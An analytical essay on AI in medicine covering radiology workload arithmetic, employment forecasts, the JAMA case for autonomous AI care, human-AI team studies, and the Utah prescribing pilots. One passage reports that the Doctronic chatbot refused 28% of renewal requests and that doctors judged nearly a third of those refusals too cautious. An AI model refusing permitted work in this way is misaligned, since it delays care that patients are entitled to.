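If reading takes 36% of a radiologist's working time and AI halves that time, the labour needed per scan falls to 1 − (0.36 × 0.5) = 0.82 of the original amount. If the number of scans then rises by 25%, the total labour needed is 0.82 × 1.25 = 1.025 times the original. Employers would need slightly more radiologists even though each one reads twice as fast. The number needed would stay the same if scans rose by about 22%, because 1/0.82 is about 1.22.

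Other assumptions give very different results:

| Share of time spent reading | Reading time saved | Growth in scans | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 50% | 25% | 102.5% |
| 36% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 36% | 100% | 25% | 80% |
| 67% | 50% | 25% | 83% |
| 67% | 90% | 25% | 50% |
| 67% | 90% | 100% | 79% |

The need for radiologists falls in every row except the first, which is based on the assumption that their other duties grow in step with the number of scans. Phone calls about urgent findings probably do, but teaching may not. If none of these duties grew, the total would be 0.64 + (0.36 × 0.5 × 1.25) = 0.865, and hospitals would need 13.5% less labour.

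Langlotz estimated in more detail how 15 uses of AI would affect each of a radiologist's tasks over five years. The largest time savings would come from having AI draft reports and clear normal X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist. Altogether, AI would reduce the hours needed by 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%. Langlotz nevertheless considers job losses unlikely, because growth in imaging should more than offset the hours saved.

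His own figures leave this in doubt. The number of scans would have to grow 49% within five years to offset a 33% cut in hours. CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, growing about 41% every five years, and the overall caseload grew more slowly. At 41% growth, hospitals would need about 95% of today's hours. But Langlotz did not model the growth in scans, and he thinks his estimate of AI's effect is probably too high because few hospitals will adopt every tool. Hospitals with unfilled posts could also eliminate those posts before dismissing anyone.

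### Early or wrong?

Hinton has revised his forecast several times. In 2023 he said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to The New Republic. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly (GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026)). In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and "way early". He said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who did not much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He said he did not know for sure whether there would be fewer radiologists.

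The arithmetic partly supports the view that he was early. Radiologists' jobs have been safe under conditions that could change. A general-purpose model that reads a whole scan would solve the problem of narrow coverage, and Medicare could change its payment rule. If AI saved most of the reading time, the number of scans would have to grow very fast to keep all radiologists employed.

A doctor in training, writing in The New Republic, fairly objects that people can keep pushing back the dates of such predictions no matter how often they fail. Hinton's claim about reading scans can reasonably be called early, but his advice on training was wrong. Whether to train someone who will qualify in five years depends on when AI will be able to do the work, and even if AI reads every scan by 2036, patients needed radiologists in the meantime. The same writer knows at least a few people who chose other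 careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

Gans draws a more hopeful conclusion, arguing that radiology seemed more exposed to AI than almost any other job, so its survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. But payment rules and malpractice insurance protect radiologists in ways that they do not protect, say, software developers, so radiology's survival is weak evidence about jobs without those protections.

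### Forecasts for doctors and nurses

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines individual predictions of how US employment will change relative to 2025. These were the forecasts on December 5, 2026:

| Occupation | Year | Forecasters | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2030 | 39 | −5.6% | +2.1% | +8.9% |
| Physicians | 2035 | 50 | −5.1% | +4.0% | +13.3% |
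| Registered nurses | 2030 | 43 | +0.3% | +7.7% | +17.9% |
| Registered nurses | 2035 | 56 | +1.4% | +11.8% | +28.7% |

The combined forecast implies more than a one-in-four chance that the US will have fewer physicians in 2035 than in 2025. The medians for 2035 are almost the same as in June 2026, although several forecasters of AI capabilities sharply shortened their timelines in November.

The forecasters who explain their reasoning mostly discuss patients and institutions. On Metaculus' *Physicians* page, Ľuboš Saloky expects demand to grow faster than supply and AI to have little effect in either direction. Nathan Metzger cites legal accountability and the difficulty of physical work on the human body, and Adonis da Silva thinks people will still value human contact. On the *Registered Nurses* page, forecasters mainly cite the ageing population and hands-on care. Metaculus' median forecast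 for software developers is a 10% fall by 2035, so its users do expect some professionals to lose their jobs to AI.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official projection for physicians is nearly identical, at 4% growth from 2025 to 2035. It expects 3% growth for radiologists, from 28,700 jobs to 29,600. For nurses, its *Registered Nurses* page projected 5% growth from 2024 to 2034, less than half the Metaculus median for a slightly later period. The agreement on physicians is only weak evidence that AI will have little effect, because the bureau says in *Employment Projections* (2026) that it generally adjusts for new technologies conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of a long-term change.

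### Why headcount is a poor measure of capability

The number of radiologists employed in the US does not, on its own, show how well AI reads scans. That number could be 3% higher in 2035 than it is now if AI stopped improving tomorrow. It could rise by the same amount if AI came to read every kind of scan better than any radiologist, as long as Medicare still required a physician's final reading and the number of scans kept growing.

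The number of doctors also depends on how many the country trains. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* reports a projection of 47,119 radiologists in 2055 if training positions stay at their 2024 level and 52,591 if they increase. That difference of more than 5,000 is unrelated to AI's capabilities. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* reports that some radiologists doubt anyone can project their numbers 30 years ahead.

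Jobs can also outlast the need for them. In a post introducing its forecasts, Metaculus quotes Patrick Molgaard's example of workers who developed photographs. Their task was effectively obsolete by 2010, but it took another five years for their number to halve.

AI could increase employment in one clinical job by helping people in that job do the work of doctors. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries that hospitals will be tempted to replace doctors with nurses once AI is advanced enough. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects the number of nurse practitioners, who can diagnose and prescribe, to grow by 41% by 2035, though it attributes this growth to team-based care. Nursing jobs could therefore increase with very capable AI or with no AI at all. Forecasters could measure capability better by predicting how many minutes a radiologist spends on each scan, or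 how accurately AI reads scans that no radiologist has seen.

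## Forecasts that AI will practise without a doctor

Hinton's forecast concerned one specialty. In August 2026 *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), published a broader one, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla, who runs a virtual clinic. They argued that AI working by itself will soon give better care than doctors in some parts of medicine, and that a doctor who supervises the AI will probably make its care worse. If they are right, the standard precaution of keeping a human in charge will at some point start to harm patients.

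### The argument in *JAMA*

Emanuel and colleagues divide the mental work of medicine into five tasks: gathering relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. After reviewing articles published since January 2024, they concluded that generative AI already matches or outperforms doctors on all five. They expect the gap to widen, because the models are improving while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. They also infer from experiments in medicine and other fields that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, it does better alone than with a person. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

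Much of the evidence for these forecasts comes from AMIE and MAI-DxO, which outscored doctors in simulated consultations and on hard published cases. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that in the AMIE study, the system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. For chronic disease, forecasters cite the trial of a smart speaker that adjusted insulin doses. The speaker followed fixed rules, so the trial is weak evidence about language models.

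A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but Emanuel and colleagues set it aside because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Their own evidence includes results from GPT-4, which is also out of date. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because if models keep improving, newer ones should match an old model's successes but may not repeat its failures. However, a written case that overstates GPT-4's ability by supplying all the facts will overstate a newer model's ability in the same way.

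Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several limits that the four acknowledge. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. A few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, for example at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and at handling cases with atypical features. Models can still behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail, and robots cannot perform surgery or deliver babies by themselves. The four also make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

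Two of the four stand to gain financially if regulators and insurers accept care without doctors. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and his father has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Neal Khosla as saying that Curai's mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. Their financial interest is a good reason to look closely at which studies they chose, but it does not make those studies wrong.

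### Doctors, AI and the two together

Three experiments compared doctors alone, doctors with a language model, and the model alone. In Goh and colleagues' trial of diagnosis on six written cases, access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors. The same group's second trial tested management decisions, such as whether to start a drug or order another test. In a Google study published in *Nature* in 2025, McDuff and colleagues gave 20 doctors 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each.

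| Experiment | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff, right diagnosis in the list | 36.1% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 68% |

The last column is the doctors' gain from using AI, divided by the gain they would have made by matching the AI's own score. Doctors with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of the experiments, which supports Emanuel and colleagues. In the management trial, though, involving a doctor lowered the score by less than a point.

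None of these experiments tested doctors supervising AI. The doctors wrote their own answers and could consult the model if they liked. A supervisor starts from the AI's answer and decides whether to change it, which may be easier. Doctors who never asked GPT-4 the useful question would score badly, but might have approved its answer if they had seen it first.

The broader claim about teams rests on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. Most of the AI in those experiments was older and non-generative.

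The same three researchers published an update in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, read the studies and extracted results from 420 papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The results are reported in standard deviations. On a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would average about 5 points above people alone, but 3.5 points below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself.

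The update weakens one part of the earlier pattern, because adding AI no longer clearly improved on people's own work when they were the stronger partner. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests a better way to combine them. The researchers caution that this is an association, and that the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

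*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone ("full complementarity"). Teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they saw one after the other.

An experiment with 227 radiologists gives a reason for the shortfall. Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard found that an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them, yet giving them its results did not improve their average accuracy. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiologists gave the model's output less weight than it deserved. Emanuel and colleagues call the general tendency to override a program's advice, even after learning that the program is more accurate, algorithm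 aversion. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among experts.

Some studies find that doctors hold AI back, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study with simulated patients, found no significant difference between doctors with AI and AI alone. The estimate was so uncertain that the assisted doctors' odds of a correct answer could have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high.

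Together, the studies support a narrower claim than the one in *JAMA*: when an AI outperforms a doctor, adding the doctor seldom improves on the AI's results. Adding the doctor makes the results noticeably worse on some tasks but not on others, and it did not do so in the management trial.

### When a supervisor does harm

A short formula shows when supervision helps. Let A be the share of cases the AI gets right, q the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils, and r the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects. The accuracy of the supervised system is

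A(1 − q) + (1 − A)r

Suppose the AI is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and a supervising doctor makes 10% of its right answers wrong and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. The doctor introduces 90 errors and corrects 40, so the supervised system is right for 850 patients, 50 fewer than the AI alone. The doctor lowers accuracy despite being four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one.

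Supervision raises accuracy only if the doctor corrects more wrong answers than they introduce. If A is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and q is the share of its right answers that the doctor makes wrong, then r/q must be greater than A/(1 − A). So r must be more than nine times q when the AI is 90% accurate, and more than 99 times q when it is 99% accurate. The table assumes that the doctor corrects 40% of the wrong answers at every level of AI accuracy.

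| AI alone | With a doctor who spoils 10% of right answers | With a doctor who spoils 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 81.3% |
| 90% | 85% | 93.1% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 98.4% |

Emanuel made this argument in his interview with Southwick, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. If a doctor corrected 40% of that AI's mistakes but spoiled more than about one in 2,500 of its right answers, supervision would lower accuracy. If both rates stay the same while AI improves, supervision must eventually do harm.

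But hospitals can change both numbers by choosing which cases the doctor reviews. The AI in the earlier example is 98% confident about 800 patients and 58% confident about 200, and is right exactly that often. It gets 784 of the first group and 116 of the second right, or 900 in all. If the same doctor reviews only the 200 uncertain cases, and makes 10% of the right answers wrong and corrects 40% of the wrong ones, about 12 patients lose a right answer and 34 gain one. The total rises to about 922, or 92% accuracy, compared with 90% for the AI alone and 85% when the doctor checks everyone.

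Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians take the rest. This depends on the AI identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, which current models do not do reliably. Clinicians may also correct fewer than 40% of errors in the cases they take, since cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.

The formula also counts every mistake equally. A doctor might make 90 correct answers wrong by ordering an unnecessary blood test, but fix 40 errors, including a missed heart attack. Accuracy would fall, but the patients would probably be better off.

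The value of r is likely to be higher in a clinic than in most experiments. A commenter on an essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad pointed out that someone has already checked the facts in a written case, which leaves a doctor little to correct. A real record may contain a mistaken diagnosis that staff have copied from note to note for ten years. The commenter cites an experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50–82% of their outputs. A doctor in the room can ask the patient whether the detail is true, and an AI could too, but only if it first treated the record as possibly wrong.

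### If doctors lose the skill

Doctors can correct an AI only if they can still do the task themselves. Emanuel and colleagues point to endoscopists who became less proficient at colonoscopy after working with AI assistance. Longreads (2025) quotes a trainee named Popokh who came to consult AI after almost every patient. One day he realised that he had not thought about a single patient independently, and he decided to settle on his own diagnosis before consulting AI. This is one person's account, but it describes how relying on AI can become a habit.

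Deskilling has little effect on the supervised system's accuracy in the first example. If r falls from 40% to 20%, accuracy falls only from 85% to 83%, because the AI gives few wrong answers for doctors to correct. Deskilling does much more harm when the AI is unavailable. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. A hospital that stopped using doctors as supervisors would therefore still have to keep up some doctors' skills.

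The *JAMA* essay draws an analogy with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997. For a few years after that, a strong player could still add something to a computer's play, but by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. Medicine may go the same way for tasks in which all the facts are available. But much of a doctor's work is finding out the facts, which chess players don't have to do because they can see the whole board.

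### Replies from the AMA, Wachter and Prasad

The AMA calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. That week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that makes physicians responsible for balancing competing risks and considering each patient's circumstances and preferences.

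The AMA's best reason, found in the framework, is that there is no single correct answer to whether a patient should accept a higher risk of bleeding to lower the risk of another heart attack, so a high accuracy score does not determine who should decide. However, this is an argument for involving the patient at least as much as for involving a doctor, and an AI could ask about preferences too. Whyte's question about chest pain is weaker. The woman in the earlier example needs people to attach electrodes, take blood and open her artery, but Emanuel and colleagues never claimed that a language model could do any of that. The AMA also represents doctors, so it has an interest in the answer, as the Khoslas do.

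Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, gave his forecast before the *JAMA* essay appeared. His book *A Giant Leap* predicts that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI, and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". In a KFF podcast in May 2026, he discussed whether future doctors will be curators rather than diagnosticians. The best argument for his ranking is that doctors and AI have different information. The doctor can see and touch the patient, while the AI draws on far more medical literature. The trials above removed most of that difference by giving both the same text.

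His phrase also allows that autonomous AI could do a lot of good, since economy class is worse than business class but much better than not travelling, and many patients currently wait months or get no care. Wachter and Emanuel seem to agree on how AI should qualify, since they and a third researcher proposed a licensing framework for it in *JAMA* earlier in 2026. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Wachter's colleague Ranji adds the objection about outcomes, citing the Kenyan trial in which better notes and plans did not measurably reduce treatment failure.

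Prasad thinks the essay's central claim is entirely possible, including that doctors make AI's decisions worse. He does not think patients' need for human contact protects doctors' jobs. He suggests that an oncologist may spend 5% of the week talking about the end of life, and that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could have many of those conversations. He answers concerns about the Khoslas' financial interests by saying that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend.

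He objects mainly to the debate itself. He argues that doctors can usefully debate what to do in clinic tomorrow, such as whether to extend a patient's blood thinner, but nobody can settle what AI will do in 2030 by writing about it. This is fair for a single consultation, but medical schools are now training people who will practise into the 2060s, and legislators need years to write liability rules. Both schools and legislators have to act on some forecast, even if it is only that nothing will change.

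### What AI may already do alone

For years, regulators have let some narrow tools, such as the eye-screening device IDx-DR, work without a clinician. In Europe, the program ChestLink gained approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal. Both tools answer a limited question and pass abnormal results to a person.

Prescribing is a larger step, because US law reserves it for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for one company and one product for a limited time. In January 2026 it agreed to do this for Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and answers questions about their health, and the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database. It can then approve 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or refer the patient to a doctor. The chatbot could originally renew prescriptions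 for 191 common drugs. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Reports that AI is prescribing without a doctor are premature. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Utah's programme with Doctronic was still in its first phase in November, with a clinician authorising every request. Utah has also made the next phase harder to reach. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could apply, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. In the next phase, the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, and the company will check 10% of its decisions.

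Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of them found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

Of every 1,000 renewals that the AI recommended, the first doctor held up about 90, and a second doctor would have approved about 60 of those. To apply the formula, suppose the second doctors were right and the first doctors missed no mistakes. The AI was then 97% accurate, and the first doctors caught all 30 of its wrong recommendations but also held up 60 of its 970 right ones, or about 6%. Supervision would therefore have lowered accuracy to 94%.

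That does not mean Utah should drop the review. A doctor who wrongly held up a renewal caused a delay and an extra question, while a wrong renewal could harm the patient. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and two doctors agreeing is not proof that they are right. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

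The AI refused the other 28% of renewal requests, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. This would be more convenient for patients, but the system would probably also approve more renewals that need a doctor.

In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board wanted the state to suspend the programme, partly because renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient. For example, the woman whose ticagrelor may be making her breathless might blame her age and not mention the symptom. A chatbot that asks about breathlessness would send her to a doctor if she reported it, but might otherwise renew the drug.

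A newer Utah pilot goes further by letting AI issue a first prescription. Nolla Health's app assesses photographs of a patient's face and chooses among approved creams and gels for acne, but does not treat severe cases or prescribe tablets. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
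2. The AI prescribes by itself for the next 500, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.
3. A doctor reviews a sample of its prescriptions once a week.

The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Acne is a sensible place to start because a wrong cream seldom does lasting damage. The second stage will be a better test of autonomy than anything Doctronic has done, because patients will receive the treatment before a doctor sees the case.

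### Licences and liability

Even in these pilots, a doctor is the prescriber of record. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this is a licensed physician employed by the company, and patients keep their full right to sue for malpractice. The company must carry insurance that covers errors by the AI, or set aside its own money for them. This arrangement ensures that someone can be held responsible, but it may be unfair to the physician, who will answer for thousands of decisions without having seen most of them.

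The Cicero Institute, a policy group, wants states to license the company instead. Its model law, the AI Clinical Services Act, would let "Fully Autonomous AI" diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human involved in each case, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). A new provider would receive a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on the basis of its sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed. The AMA holds that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

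A state cannot waive federal law, and the FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether Nolla's system is a device that needed FDA review first. Doctronic considers its chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether it had sought the FDA's permission (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

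In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might judge devices that use generative AI, and invited comments until October 19. The approach it describes would rate each function by how independently the function acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the AI only supplies information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

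The FDA's proposal would require a device to show its competence roughly as a doctor does, first on standard tests and then in increasingly realistic settings. Where a question has no single right answer, the standard could be a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It is only seeking views and has not changed any rules. The most relevant recent clearance, of UpDoc in December 2025, is much more modest. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision, much like the smart speaker in the insulin trial.

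Payment may hold autonomous care back as much as the law does. According to epocrates, US insurers have no category for care delivered without a clinician, so a company would have to charge patients directly or bill under a clinician's name. Emanuel told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment all need solutions before AI can spread widely, and that "none of them are set up". He also expects the public to forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine, in which case matching doctors' error rates will not be enough for AI to be allowed to practise alone.

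### 2030 and 2046

In June 2026, 26 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of November 2046 for AI independently prescribing most medication in the United States, with a range from May 2038 to March 2068. That is 16 years after the date in *JAMA*, but the two forecasts concern different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and colleagues | Autonomous AI is ready for some, maybe many, workflows | By 2030 |
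| Manifold | A major regulator lets AI diagnose without direct human oversight | 15% before 2028; 32% from 2028 to 2032 |
| Metaculus | AI independently prescribes most US medication | Median of November 2046 |

The middle row comes from Manifold's *When will a medical AI bot be authorized*, a play-money prediction market. It had very few traders, so its percentages deserve little weight. The question is also worded so loosely that IDx-DR arguably meets it already.

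The 2030 forecast is similarly hard to prove wrong. "Some" workflows could mean only two, and a sceptic could say that diabetic eye screening had already fulfilled the forecast when it was made. "Many" would be a real test, but because of the word "maybe", the forecast would not be wrong if that did not happen. A more useful version would name the workflows, such as renewing blood pressure tablets or treating uncomplicated urinary infections, and state how AI alone must compare with supervised AI in real patients.

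Both dates could be right, because AI could be ready for one task long before it does most of the work. Suppose AI issues 1% of US prescriptions by itself in 2030. If that share then doubled every 2.8 years, which would be fast for medicine, it would reach half in 2046. The share also depends on how many prescriptions the law lets AI write, and how many of those patients and clinics hand over to it. If the law allowed AI to write 80% of all prescriptions, it would have to write about 63% of those to reach half. If legal exclusions for controlled drugs, hospital care and unstable patients kept the permitted share below half, AI could not write a majority of prescriptions, however good it was.

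The Metaculus forecast of 2046 also predates the shorter AI timelines of November 2026, and it may be too late if AI surpasses human experts by 2030. But Metaculus users barely changed their forecasts of physician employment, so they may not revise this one much either.

A strict reading of "independently" could delay the Metaculus date further. In Utah's plan for Doctronic, the AI will eventually question the patient, check the record and send the order, but a physician's name will stay on the prescription. Whoever resolves the Metaculus question could decide that such an order is not independent. If other states copy this arrangement, AI could do most of the country's routine prescribing for years before the question resolves.
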